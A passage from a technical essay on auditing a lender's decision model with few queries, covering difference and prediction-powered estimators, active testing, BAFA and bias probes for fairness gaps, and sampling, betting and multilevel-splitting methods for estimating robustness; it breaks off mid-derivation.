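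To see why this is possible, suppose we split the examples by label and average the features in each group. Each average consists of $d$ noisy numbers, one per feature, so neither is reliable. But the squared distance between the two averages is a single sum of $d$ terms, and much of the noise in those terms averages out. Kong and Valiant's estimator instead compares the examples in pairs, and its error is on the order of $\sqrt{d+n}/n$ for $n$ examples. With 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

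The saving shrinks if the features are correlated in an unknown way and disappears without further assumptions. For yes/no answers, the proofs require normally distributed features, labels that follow a logistic model, and equal numbers of each label, so they would not cover a lender that approves 62% of applicants.

This approach would not reduce the number of examples needed to estimate the parity gap either. Reaching a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ examples. This is the geometric mean of $d$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it is never less than the smaller of the two, which is roughly the number an auditor of a linear model already needs to estimate the gap. The quality of the best fit is harder to estimate because one cannot average the errors of a model one has not found, whereas the auditor can query the lender's model directly.

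*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies whether someone else can do the learning while the auditor only checks the result. An untrusted prover proposes a model and claims that no member of the class does much better. A verifier must check this claim using some random examples of its own.

If the verifier knows that some model in the class makes no errors, it can check a proposed model by testing it on only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ fresh examples, however complicated the class is. Without that knowledge, a model that errs on 15% of examples could be the best in the class or one of the worst.

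The prover can show that every income threshold makes errors. Suppose 10% of all cases are approvals at low incomes and another 10% are refusals at higher incomes. Any threshold either refuses all of the first group or approves all of the second, so it errs on at least 10% of cases. The verifier only has to check the two percentages.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a class whose members consist of $d$ thresholds side by side. Verifying a result takes about $\sqrt d$ examples, while learning, or measuring the best possible fit without a prover, takes on the order of $d$. But they also construct a class, made of random rules that approve exactly half of all inputs, for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for further cases in which verifying takes less data than learning.

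The verifier may also need only a simpler kind of access. For a broad class of models that includes decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover make queries while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier tells the prover which queries to make and includes some whose answers it already has, so it can catch a prover that gives false answers.

Auditing is easier when the lender hands over its model. The model has to match the lender's decisions, and a truthful copy matches all of them, so the auditor doesn't need to know how well the rest of the class would do. The earlier check of 60 random applicants from each group is enough for a model of any size, provided the lender answers those queries with the model it really uses.

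### If the lender's model is outside the class

An auditor can rely on fewer queries only if the assumed model class is correct. Suppose the auditor in the income example assumes a single threshold, but the lender refuses everyone up to level 40 and everyone from level 61 to level 75. The lender then approves 20% of the protected group and 70% of everyone else, so the true gap is 0.50.

The auditor queries level 51 and gets an approval, then levels 26 and 38 and gets refusals, then level 44 and gets an approval. The remaining thresholds run from 38 to 43, so the auditor stops after four queries and reports a gap of 0.81. This estimate was supposed to be certain, but it is off by 0.31.

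The audit does not reveal the mistake, and the optimal algorithm cannot reveal it. Like CAL, that algorithm only queries applicants on whom the remaining candidates disagree, so every answer leaves at least one candidate. The practical algorithm can run into contradictions, but it doesn't always. Here too, a first guess of 40 would pass its test at levels 38 and 44.

The auditor could widen the class to allow for such a band of refusals, but the number of queries needed rises quickly. To show that no band covers more than a tenth of the applicants outside the protected group, the auditor needs at least eight approvals spread across the upper 50 levels. That takes more queries than the whole audit did under the narrower class, and it addresses only one kind of exception.

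Goldreich and colleagues suggested testing whether the target belongs to the assumed class before trying to learn it. Kong and Valiant give such a test for linear rules when the features are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and it needs only on the order of $\sqrt d$ random examples. It distinguishes answers that some linear rule reproduces perfectly from answers that every linear rule gets wrong for at least some fixed share of applicants. If that share is larger than the auditor can tolerate, a lender that passes the test may still have a gap far from the estimate.

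Checking one of the remaining candidates on 60 random applicants from each group, as before, avoids that problem. In the example, about 18 of the 60 predictions outside the protected group would be wrong.

Stopping early can make this check fail, however, because a threshold that is off by one level misclassifies about 2% of the protected group and would pass all 60 checks there only 30% of the time. The auditor should therefore use the two or three extra queries needed to find the exact threshold first. If the lender uses a single threshold, the whole audit takes 127 queries, compared with 2,952 for direct sampling. If the check fails, the auditor can switch to direct sampling and count the 120 random answers towards the sample.

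## Using an imperfect copy to guide and correct direct estimates

A copy that fails the check on random applicants can still be useful, because it may predict the lender's answers correctly for, say, 95% of applicants. The auditor can use fresh random queries to measure the copy's mistakes and subtract their effect from the estimate.

### Correcting the copy's average

For one group, the auditor runs the copy $\hat h$ on a large pool of $N$ applicants without querying the lender, and then queries the lender about $n$ fresh random applicants from the same group. The *difference estimator* of the group's approval rate is

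$$\hat r=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat h(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i)-\hat h(x_i)\big),$$

where the $\tilde x_j$ are the pool and the $x_i$ are the fresh applicants. The first term is the plug-in estimate. The second adds $1/n$ for each fresh applicant the copy wrongly refuses and subtracts $1/n$ for each one it wrongly approves. The auditor does this for both groups and takes the difference.

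The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the copy is. On average, the first term equals the copy's approval rate and the second equals the lender's rate minus the copy's, so the copy's rate cancels. This holds as long as the auditor finishes the copy before drawing the fresh applicants, and draws both the pool and the fresh applicants at random from the group.

The copy that missed the lender's stricter cutoff for the protected group approved 62% of both groups, so it showed no gap when the true gap was 0.12. Among 154 new applicants from the protected group, the auditor would find about 18 whom the copy approves and the lender refuses. Subtracting that share, about 0.12, from the copy's approval rate for the group recovers the gap.

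The copy's quality affects only the variance. Each difference $h(x_i)-\hat h(x_i)$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$, so its average square is the share $q$ of the group on whom copy and lender disagree, and its variance is at most $q$. With a large pool, the 95% margin for the gap is therefore at most about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q_0+q_1}{n}}.$$

If the copy is wrong about 5% of each group, the plug-in estimate of the gap could be off by as much as 0.10. By a normal approximation, the corrected estimate reaches a margin of 0.05 with 154 fresh queries per group, while direct sampling needs 769. Computing the copy's gap on a pool of 100,000 applicants per group, rather than the whole population, adds about 0.0002 to the margin.

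Fitting the copy also takes queries. At this tolerance, the correction saves 615 queries per group, or 1,230 across both groups, so a copy that took more than that to fit would increase the total. At a tolerance of 0.01, the correction needs about 3,840 queries per group instead of 19,200, so the copy can take far more queries to fit and still reduce the total. Reusing a copy from an earlier audit requires no new queries for fitting, and the corrected estimate is still unbiased even if the lender has changed its model since.

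The figure of 154 is optimistic, because the auditor would see only about eight disagreements per group, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. Hoeffding's inequality would require nearly 6,000 queries per group, because it depends only on the range of each term, which is now twice as wide. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. If the auditor knew that the copy was wrong about at most 5% of each group, Bernstein's inequality would guarantee the tolerance with 347 queries per group, compared with 1,476 for direct sampling under Hoeffding's.

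If the copy is very good, the auditor may see no disagreements, which makes the estimated margin zero. That is absurd, so the auditor can fall back on the earlier check of 60 random applicants from each group.

### When the copy is too poor to help

Survey statisticians have long used the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses predictions from a machine-learning model and extends the estimator from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Its confidence intervals do not require the model to be accurate.

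A valid interval can still be wider than the one from direct sampling. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the pool is much larger than the sample, the correction narrows the interval only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the true answers. If the lender approves half of each group and the copy's predictions are random, with approval and denial equally likely, the correction doubles the number of queries needed for an interval of the same width, from 769 to 1,537 per group.

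Low disagreement does not guarantee an improvement either. If the lender approves only 5% of applicants, a copy that refuses everyone disagrees with the lender on only 5% of them. The copy's approval rate is zero, so the correction equals the approval rate among the fresh applicants, and the auditor gains nothing over direct sampling.

*PPI++* (2023) avoids most of the risk by giving the copy a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

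$$\hat r(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat h(\tilde x_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat h(x_i)\right).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is direct sampling, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the difference estimator. The bracketed term averages zero, so any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. The method estimates the best weight from the data. For the coin-tossing copy, the best weight is zero. For the copy that is wrong 5% of the time, with balanced errors and approval rates of 50%, the best weight is 0.9, and the auditor needs 146 queries per group instead of the 154 needed with $\lambda=1$.

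The weighted estimate is never worse than direct sampling in large samples, but it can be worse in small ones because the auditor has to estimate the weight. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, weighting helps only if the correlation between the copy's predictions and the model's answers exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. With 154 queries, that threshold is about 0.08, which any useful copy should exceed.

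### Keeping the fitting queries separate

As with fidelity, the auditor has to measure the copy's mistakes on answers not used to fit it. If a flexible copy reproduced all the fitting answers exactly, the "corrected" estimate would equal the plug-in estimate but have a falsely narrow interval. Song and colleagues call reusing the fitting answers in this way "double-dipping". When they tried it on housing prices predicted from satellite images, the intervals were too narrow to contain the true value as often as they should have.

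Setting aside half of the queries for the correction solves the problem but leaves fewer for fitting. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses every answer for both purposes. The auditor divides the answers into, say, ten parts and fits ten copies, each on nine of the parts. Each copy predicts the answers in the part it was not fitted on, and the auditor averages the mistakes across all ten. In the experiments, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than splitting the data in half, with about the intended coverage.

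All of these methods require the queried applicants to be representative. In a medical study, doctors may have ordered the expensive test only for the sickest patients, and Song and colleagues warn that researchers can rarely prove that such data are representative. An auditor avoids this problem by choosing at random whom to query, unless the lender declines to answer some of the queries. If the unanswered queries are mostly about applicants the lender would refuse, direct sampling and the corrected estimate are both biased.

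The same correction works for other expensive measurements. If a model replies in text, software can classify every reply as a yes or a no, and people can check a random sample to remove the bias from misreadings. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for deciding which items justify an expensive rating. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) uses predictions to fill in missing true outcomes, which auditors need for measures such as equalised odds. In two audits, one on health records and one on medical images, this reduced the variance by about 50%, roughly as much as doubling the number of known outcomes. The method reduces the number of outcomes the auditor has to collect, but not the number of queries to the model.

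### Letting the copy choose the queries

So far the auditor has chosen fresh applicants at random. But many applicants are easy to predict, so the auditor learns little by querying them. It would be more efficient to query mostly borderline cases, where the copy is likely to be wrong.

Averaging the answers to such queries gives a biased estimate. Suppose a fifth of the protected group is borderline, and the lender approves 30% of these applicants and 55% of the rest. The overall approval rate is then 50%. If half of the queries go to borderline applicants, the average answer is 42.5%. This error of 0.075 exceeds the tolerance, and more queries of the same kind would not reduce it.

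The auditor can remove the bias with the same kind of weights that correct for a mismatched population. The weight for each kind of applicant is its share of the group divided by its share of the queries. Borderline applicants make up 20% of the group and 50% of the queries, so each of their answers gets a weight of 0.4, and every other answer gets a weight of 1.6. This brings the weighted average back to 50%.

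The auditor has to know the selection probabilities. Weighting again fails for applicants who have no chance of selection, such as those ranked lower when the auditor queries only the top of a ranking.

The method in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) combines weighting with the difference estimator. It estimates how many of a fixed set of questions a language model answers correctly, using a surrogate fitted to other models' past results. Applied to one group of $N$ applicants, it would work as follows. Before query $t$, the surrogate gives each applicant $j$ a predicted probability of approval $\hat p_j$, and the auditor selects applicant $I$ with probability $q_t(I)$. The query then yields the estimate

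$$\phi_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{h(x_I)-\hat p_I}{N\,q_t(I)},$$

and the auditor averages these estimates over all queries. To see that each one is unbiased, multiply the second term by the probability of selecting each applicant and add up the results. The $q_t$ cancels, which leaves the average mistake over the whole group.

The auditor can update the surrogate after each answer. No answer is used to correct a prediction it influenced, because the surrogate makes each prediction before the auditor sees the answer. The method selects a share $\tau$ of its queries uniformly at random. With $\tau=0.2$, each mistake counts at most five times, so a single unlucky query cannot dominate the estimate.

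Suppose the copy is wrong about 5% of each group, with errors on 1% of the cases it is sure about, which make up four fifths of the group, and on 21% of the rest. *Neyman allocation*, a rule from survey sampling, divides the queries between these two parts in proportion to each part's size times the standard deviation of the mistakes in it. With this rule, 91 queries per group, about 49 of them in the unsure fifth, give the same margin of 0.05 as 154 random queries.

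If the copy's confidence is misplaced, the estimate remains unbiased but becomes less precise. If the error rate is really 5% in both parts, the same 91 queries give a margin of 0.079, compared with 0.065 for 91 random queries. The auditor should therefore calculate the margin from the observed mistakes rather than the ones the copy predicted.

Researchers who evaluate models call this approach *active testing*. In the experiments in *Active Testing* (2021), choosing test cases without reweighting clearly overstated the model's error, as expected when the selection favours difficult cases. Rules designed to select training data also did worse than a simpler rule that favoured cases the model was uncertain about. A learner can ignore cases whose outcomes are inherently random, since more data will not make them predictable, but those cases still contribute to the error rate an evaluator wants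 to measure.

Active testing can require a lot of computation when the surrogate is a large model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to train the surrogate and make predictions. It also adds a way to estimate the result's accuracy from a single run. Auditors need this estimate because the true value is unknown outside experiments.

In practice the savings have been modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used one language model as a surrogate for a larger one from the same family. On a test of general knowledge, its method needed 144 labelled questions to match the accuracy of 200 chosen at random. Across all benchmarks, it reduced the average squared error by at most 28% with 70 labels.

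### BAFA: bounding the gap with two surrogates

An auditor who trusts the surrogate more can drop the correction. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) used a surrogate to fill in the unknown results and chose queries to improve the surrogate. For deep neural networks, this needed fewer labels than the best reweighted estimates of the time. But without the correction, the surrogate's remaining mistakes go directly into the result.

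BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditing) also relies on surrogates but tries to bound the error. Hartmann and colleagues published it in January 2026 for language models that return scores. It measures how well a model ranks cases within each group. For a classifier of toxic comments, this is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one about the same group. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' probabilities, so the auditor needs to know which comments are truly toxic.

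The audit proceeds in rounds:

1. The auditor starts with one comment from each combination of group and true label.
2. The auditor trains two surrogates based on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Both have to come within 0.01 of every score the target has returned. One maximises the fairness gap and the other minimises it.
3. The midpoint of the two gaps is the estimate, and half the distance between them is the reported uncertainty.
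4. The auditor queries the 16 comments on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, and repeats the process. Extra weight goes to combinations of group and label that the queries have covered too little.

A second version of BAFA also uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier rounds which queries will narrow the range most.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two targets, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts. The first was HateBERT, an abusive-language detector that they deliberately biased by training it on wrong labels. Its gap on comments from the CivilComments dataset was about 0.14. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. Its gap between men and women in recognising professors was between 0.02 and 0.045.

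The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs first fell below the tolerance. Stratified sampling draws random texts in proportion to each group's size, and power sampling favours texts with scores near one half.

| Method | HateBERT, 0.02 | HateBERT, 0.05 | GPT-4.1-mini, 0.02 | GPT-4.1-mini, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| BAFA with Bayesian optimisation | 256 | 132 | 356 | 180 |
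| Two surrogates, stratified queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no bounds | 1,204 | 356 | 772 | 100 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Power sampling | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

The largest saving over stratified sampling is a factor of 41, for HateBERT at a tolerance of 0.02. Most of it comes from estimating with the surrogates, since the method in the third row reaches the same tolerance with 457 queries, without clever selection of queries. The factor is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, so the true saving could be closer to a factor of nine.

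The last column is of little use for judging any of the methods. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was below 0.05, so an auditor who reported zero without sending any queries would have been within tolerance.

The criterion is also weaker than the lender's auditor requires. An average error of 0.02 allows many runs with larger errors, and the average can rise again after reaching the target. On HateBERT, BAFA's average error was still 0.020 at 250 queries. On GPT-4.1-mini, it was 0.018 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.012 for Bayesian optimisation without the bounds. An estimate taken from surrogates may stop improving before it reaches the true value, whereas additional queries keep improving an estimate from a reweighted random sample.

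BAFA's range contained the true gap in 95% to 99.9% of rounds on HateBERT, depending on the version, but in only 33% to 37% on GPT-4.1-mini, where the average miss was small, at about 0.01. The range is not a confidence interval, and Hartmann and colleagues advise treating it as a rough guide to the uncertainty when the surrogate and target differ in design.

The range can miss the target's true value because no BERT surrogate imitates the target well enough, or because training does not find the most extreme surrogates. The second problem seems serious because a network with 110 million parameters can probably match a few hundred scores and still rank the other texts in many different ways, so the full range may be far wider than the one BAFA reports. In one set of tests on the version with Bayesian optimisation, the average final width was 0.009 with eight training passes per round and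 0.139 with ten. A guarantee about the target should not depend so heavily on how long the auditor trains the surrogates.

Reweighting cannot fix this, because BAFA always takes the 16 highest-ranked texts. Its extra weights keep the mix of groups and labels close to the pool's, but within each combination the queries still favour unusual texts. A lender's auditor could use BAFA's queries to train a surrogate for approval decisions, then use fresh random queries to correct the surrogate's estimate of the parity gap. The corrected estimate would be unbiased, but the fresh queries would offset some of BAFA's reduction in the number of queries.

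BAFA is useful when queries are expensive and computing is cheap. Its training takes 17 to 40 seconds per query on a modern graphics processor. In a separate test, a single surrogate fitted to HateBERT needed roughly 500 to 750 answers before its fairness gap came close to the target's. The pair of extreme surrogates therefore did much better than an ordinary plug-in estimate.

### Bias probes: learning only the differences

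Ajarra and Basu's bias probes, published in September 2026, are designed to measure a model's unfairness while revealing little else about it. Unfairness here is the largest gap in approval rates between any two groups. Each query contains one applicant from each of the $k$ groups, and the lender returns only the differences between the model's decisions on them.

A *probe* is a function that predicts these differences. The auditor starts with a class of possible probes, such as all those that linear models could produce. The auditor then runs CAL on random combinations of applicants from a pool, with probes in place of candidate models, and computes the gaps from any probe that survives.

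The number of queries depends on the class's *star number*. Suppose that, for each combination on a list, another probe in the class differs from a given probe on that combination alone. To confirm the given probe, the auditor has to query every combination on the list, because skipping one would fail to rule out the probe that differs there. The star number is the length of the longest such list.

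For linear models with two features, the star number can be infinite. Ajarra and Basu construct a case in which the corresponding probes have a star number of only 3, so learning the differences is much easier than learning the model. They also show that the star number is infinite again if the auditor may pair any two applicants. In the case they construct, each member of the second group is a member of the first with its features rotated by 90 degrees. Real applicants do not come in such pairs, so the result does not guarantee that the lender's auditor will need fewer queries.

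The theory guarantees the share of combinations on which the final probe is right. A wrong prediction can be off by 2, such as when the probe predicts $1$ and the answer is $-1$. For two groups, a tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires a probe that is wrong on at most 2.5% of pairs.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on models trained with the COMPAS, German Credit and Student datasets. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally well below the errors from direct sampling and from rebuilding the model, except when the rebuilding method identified the exact target from a finite list of candidates. On a linear model for COMPAS, its error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are far smaller than any auditor of a lender would need, and both methods were given the type of model in advance.

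A probe can also show where the disparity occurs. For example, the auditor can average the differences over pairs at each income level to find where the groups' approval rates differ most. This does not show that income causes the disparity.

The evidence that probes protect the lender's model is weaker. Ajarra and Basu prove that finding the smallest set of queries that identifies the model is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But someone who wants to copy the model does not need the smallest set. Their other measure, *identity leakage*, is $\log_2$ of the ratio of initial to remaining candidate models. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to 20 leaks about 5.6 bits. In the experiments, probes leaked substantially less than rebuilding the model.

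The answers still reveal many individual decisions. A difference of $1$ or $-1$ shows whom the lender approved and whom it refused. With approval rates of 62% and 50%, this happens in half of all random pairs. With more groups, the differences reveal every decision in the query unless the lender approves or refuses everyone in it. If there are four groups and the lender approves half of each, seven in eight random queries reveal all four decisions.

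An auditor who can choose the pairs could learn even more. Once the auditor knows that the lender approves a particular applicant from the protected group, they can pair that applicant with anyone outside the group and learn the lender's decision on the other person. Ajarra and Basu's protocol rules this out by requiring the auditor to fix the pairing method before the audit begins. A lender that wants this protection therefore has to enforce the rule, for instance by drawing the pairs itself from an agreed pool.

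A probe's estimate is only as reliable as the assumed class, but the auditor can correct it the same way as a copy's. The auditor averages the probe's predictions over a large pool of random pairs, then draws fresh random pairs and adds the average of the lender's answer minus the probe's prediction. If the probe is wrong on 10% of pairs, by 1 each time, about 154 fresh pairs give a margin of 0.05.

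## Estimating robustness from perturbed inputs

Bias probes pair applicants from different groups. To measure robustness, the auditor pairs each random applicant $x_i$ with a version $x_i'$ altered by the stated rule $\Gamma$, and reports the share of pairs with different answers:

$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)\neq h(x_i')\big].$$

Each pair contributes 0 or 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality $n=\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ pairs are enough. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), that is 738 pairs, or 1,476 queries. This number is the same for any input size, including a million-pixel image.

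The auditor can often use fewer queries. If $\Gamma$ flips each of the lender's 20 yes/no features with probability 5%, then 36% of the altered applications are identical to the originals. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, those pairs never produce a disagreement. The auditor can therefore skip them, draw only pairs with at least one change, and multiply the disagreement rate among them by 0.64. This also shrinks the error, so 304 pairs are enough. An auditor who has already sampled approvals for the parity gap can reuse them as half of the answers and make only 304 new queries, provided the reused applicants are picked in the population's proportions.

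Here too, the original inputs have to come from the population whose robustness is being estimated. Ajarra and colleagues reported average errors of about 0.3 for pair sampling at two of three perturbation levels, using 1,000 samples and a model trained on COMPAS data. Sampling error cannot explain this, because 1,000 samples make 500 pairs, and the chance of an error of at least 0.3 with that many pairs is below one in $10^{38}$. The likely cause is that the researchers drew the pairs from the whole space of possible inputs but computed the true value on the dataset.

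A single disagreement rate describes a single size of perturbation. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use robustness curves to compare networks within and between datasets. The lender's auditor can draw a curve from one set of pairs by recording how many features each alteration changed. If $g_k$ is the disagreement rate when $k$ random features flip, then for any flipping probability $s$,

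$$r(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\binom{20}{k}s^k(1-s)^{20-k}\,g_k.$$

At 5%, fewer than 2% of pairs differ in more than three features, so the auditor should draw extra pairs that differ in many features before extending the curve to 15%.

When a model's answers are random, the auditor has to subtract the differences that arise by chance. Suppose the lender approves an applicant with probability 0.9, and the altered application with probability 0.8. The two answers differ 26% of the time, but mostly because of noise. Two queries on the original would differ 18% of the time, and two on the altered version 32%. The average of those, 25%, is the noise floor. Subtracting it leaves 0.01, the square of the change in the approval probability. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical AI agents, derives this relation and found floors that differed by a factor of eight between the agents' actions.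 It recommends testing the direction of a change with a signed comparison of the pairs, because the rate of differing answers can be near the floor even when there is a real effect.

### Similar people, similar answers

The same procedure measures individual fairness once the auditor has defined which people count as similar. For yes/no features, Ajarra and colleagues use the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two people differ, with every feature counted equally.

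Suppose one lender approves everyone without a past default, and another approves everyone from certain postcodes. If the auditor changes one of the 20 features at random, both lenders have a disagreement rate of 0.05, although few people would find their rules equally fair. If the auditor instead holds repayment history fixed and redraws the postcode from the population, the first lender's rate falls to zero, while the second's rises to 0.5 if half of all applicants live in the favoured postcodes. The auditor has to choose how to perturb the inputs and defend that choice, because queries can't determine which definition is right.

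The overall rate of inconsistent answers can also be low when the protected group's rate is high. If the protected group makes up 10% of the population and has a rate of 0.20, while everyone else has a rate of 0.01, the overall rate is 0.029. An auditor who wants to estimate the protected group's rate to within 0.05 needs the full number of pairs from that group.

### What random changes cannot rule out

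Suppose the lender's model will approve a refused applicant if five particular answers all change at once. Under the 5% rule, this happens in one of 3.2 million alterations, so even a very large random sample will probably miss it. But a consultant who learned the trick could sell it to every refused applicant.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the density of harmful perturbations from the distance to the nearest one. One model may have a few failures very close to an input, while another has none nearby but many a little further out. The second has the larger minimum distance and the higher density. Which model is more robust depends on whether the changes come from chance or from an adversary.

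The two measures tend to be correlated. Using random samples, Baluta and colleagues found the largest perturbation size at which failures remained rarer than about one in 1,000. Across their networks, this size had an average correlation of 0.86 with the size at which a standard attack succeeded. However, in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) found that the sizes certified this way were usually far too large to rule out an attack. On 12 networks that read handwritten digits, most certified sizes exceeded 100 on a scale of 255, and the attack succeeded with smaller changes. Density may help rank inputs by how hard they are to attack, but it does not establish a distance within which no attack can succeed.

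How the developer trained the model also matters. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers across seven datasets. Training against worst-case perturbations usually improved robustness to random ones too. Training for random perturbations gave better accuracy on ordinary images but less robustness to worst-case ones. A low disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence that applicants cannot game the model.

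With the lender's 20 yes/no features, the auditor can sometimes check the worst case exactly. There are 1,350 ways to change one, two or three of an applicant's answers. An auditor who queries them all learns whether any such change reverses the decision on that applicant, and needs only the model's labels to do so. Searching changes to ten features at a time on a form with 200 features would take too many queries to be feasible.

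### Showing that failures are rare

A disagreement rate of one in 10,000 may sound negligible, but a lender with a million applicants would reverse about 100 decisions over trivial changes. To show that the rate is below this level, the auditor can query pairs and hope that no answer changes. If the true rate were one in 10,000 or more, $n$ pairs would all agree with probability at most

$$(1-0.0001)^n\approx e^{-n/10{,}000}.$$

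This falls to 5% at about 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 queries. Hoeffding's inequality would require 150 million pairs, because it does not account for the low variance of a rare event.

However, even if the true rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted level, the audit has a 78% chance of finding at least one change and failing the model under this rule. An auditor who decides beforehand to tolerate one change needs about 47,400 pairs.

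PROVERO, a tool built by Baluta and colleagues, tests whether a failure rate is at or below a threshold and needs only labels. Given a user-chosen threshold and margin, it must, with high probability, answer "yes" if the rate is at or below the threshold and "no" if the rate is above the threshold by more than the margin. Either answer is acceptable in between. PROVERO starts with easier tests, such as whether the rate is far above the threshold, and uses narrower intervals only if those tests are inconclusive. In one example with a threshold of 0.1, a margin of 0.001 and a true rate of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to answer with 99% confidence. The comparison method, which estimates the rate to within half the margin, needs over 55 million.

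PROVERO reached a verdict in at least 95% of cases on 38 image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. On the digit classifiers, with a threshold of one in 10,000 and a margin of one in 1,000, it used 80,424 samples on average, 687 times fewer than the comparison method. Much of that saving reflects a poor choice of comparison, since a fixed sample of about 10,600, with a "yes" if at most four answers change, gives the same guarantees. Unlike a fixed sample, PROVERO can stop early when the failure rate is far from the threshold, but its loose bounds waste many samples when failures are rare.

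Betting does this more efficiently. The rule of 30,000 unchanged pairs is equivalent to staking all the wealth on each pair, so that it grows by 0.01% whenever the answers agree and falls to zero at the first change. A more cautious auditor can bet as if the true rate of changed answers were one in 100,000, so that each change removes only 90% of the wealth. With no changes, the wealth reaches 20 after about 33,300 pairs, and each change adds about 25,600 pairs to the number needed.

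*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) uses a related method to certify that an update leaves nearly all of a model's other decisions alone. It spreads the initial wealth evenly over bets on every possible rate, so the user does not have to guess one. For the lender, this would require about 149,000 pairs without a single change. The paper attributes the larger sample to not knowing the rate, rather than to the freedom to stop at any time, so an auditor who has a reasonable guess at the rate should use that guess.

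### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

If the model returns scores, the auditor can see how close each altered input comes to failing. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used this to adapt *multilevel splitting*, a method physicists devised around 1950 for rare events. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.50 or more, and an applicant scores 0.80. Perhaps a tenth of random alterations bring the score below 0.70, a tenth of those bring it below 0.62, a tenth of those below 0.55, and a tenth of those below 0.50. The probability of refusal is then

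$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.0001,$$

and each factor is easy to estimate.

To estimate the second factor, the auditor needs many alterations that score below 0.70. The auditor copies the ones already found and moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score back above 0.70. The auditor then uses the new sample's scores to set the next level, and repeats the process until it reaches the cutoff. If the model returns only labels, there are no intermediate levels, because each alteration either changes the answer or does not.

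Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 safety properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172 and none for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest failures even with ten billion samples. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for plain sampling.

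For the lender, splitting would probably take more queries than plain sampling. At each level, Webb and colleagues kept 10,000 alterations and moved each one 1,000 times, which takes about ten million queries. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, three rounds of moves would take 30 million queries, while plain sampling estimates the same rate with a typical error of 10% from one million. Even 100 moves per level, which worked nearly as well on the collision network, would take three million. Splitting needs fewer queries than plain sampling when failures are far rarer. At a rate of one in ten billion, plain sampling needs a trillion queries for the same 10% error.

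More efficient versions exist. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that, for a failure rate of one in 100,000, splitting needs about 100,000 queries and plain sampling ten million. They also replace the hand-made score with one learned from examples of failures. On digit classifiers, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a tuned version of ordinary splitting.

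Recent work on language models mostly relies on access that an outside auditor lacks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the model's gradients to guide its moves. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a model's internal representations to decide which partly written answers to continue. A lender could run such a test itself and report the result, but the auditor would have to trust the lender's report.

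Splitting is also unsuitable against an adversary. Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once their estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so a harmful alteration may remain in a region too improbable for the method to reach.

### Measuring robustness on a copy

An auditor with a surrogate $\hat h$ can perturb millions of applicants without querying the lender. To see when the result is reliable, consider one pair. If the surrogate predicts both of the lender's answers correctly, it also gets right whether they differ. A mistake about the pair therefore requires a wrong prediction for $x$ or for $x'$. Averaging over all pairs gives

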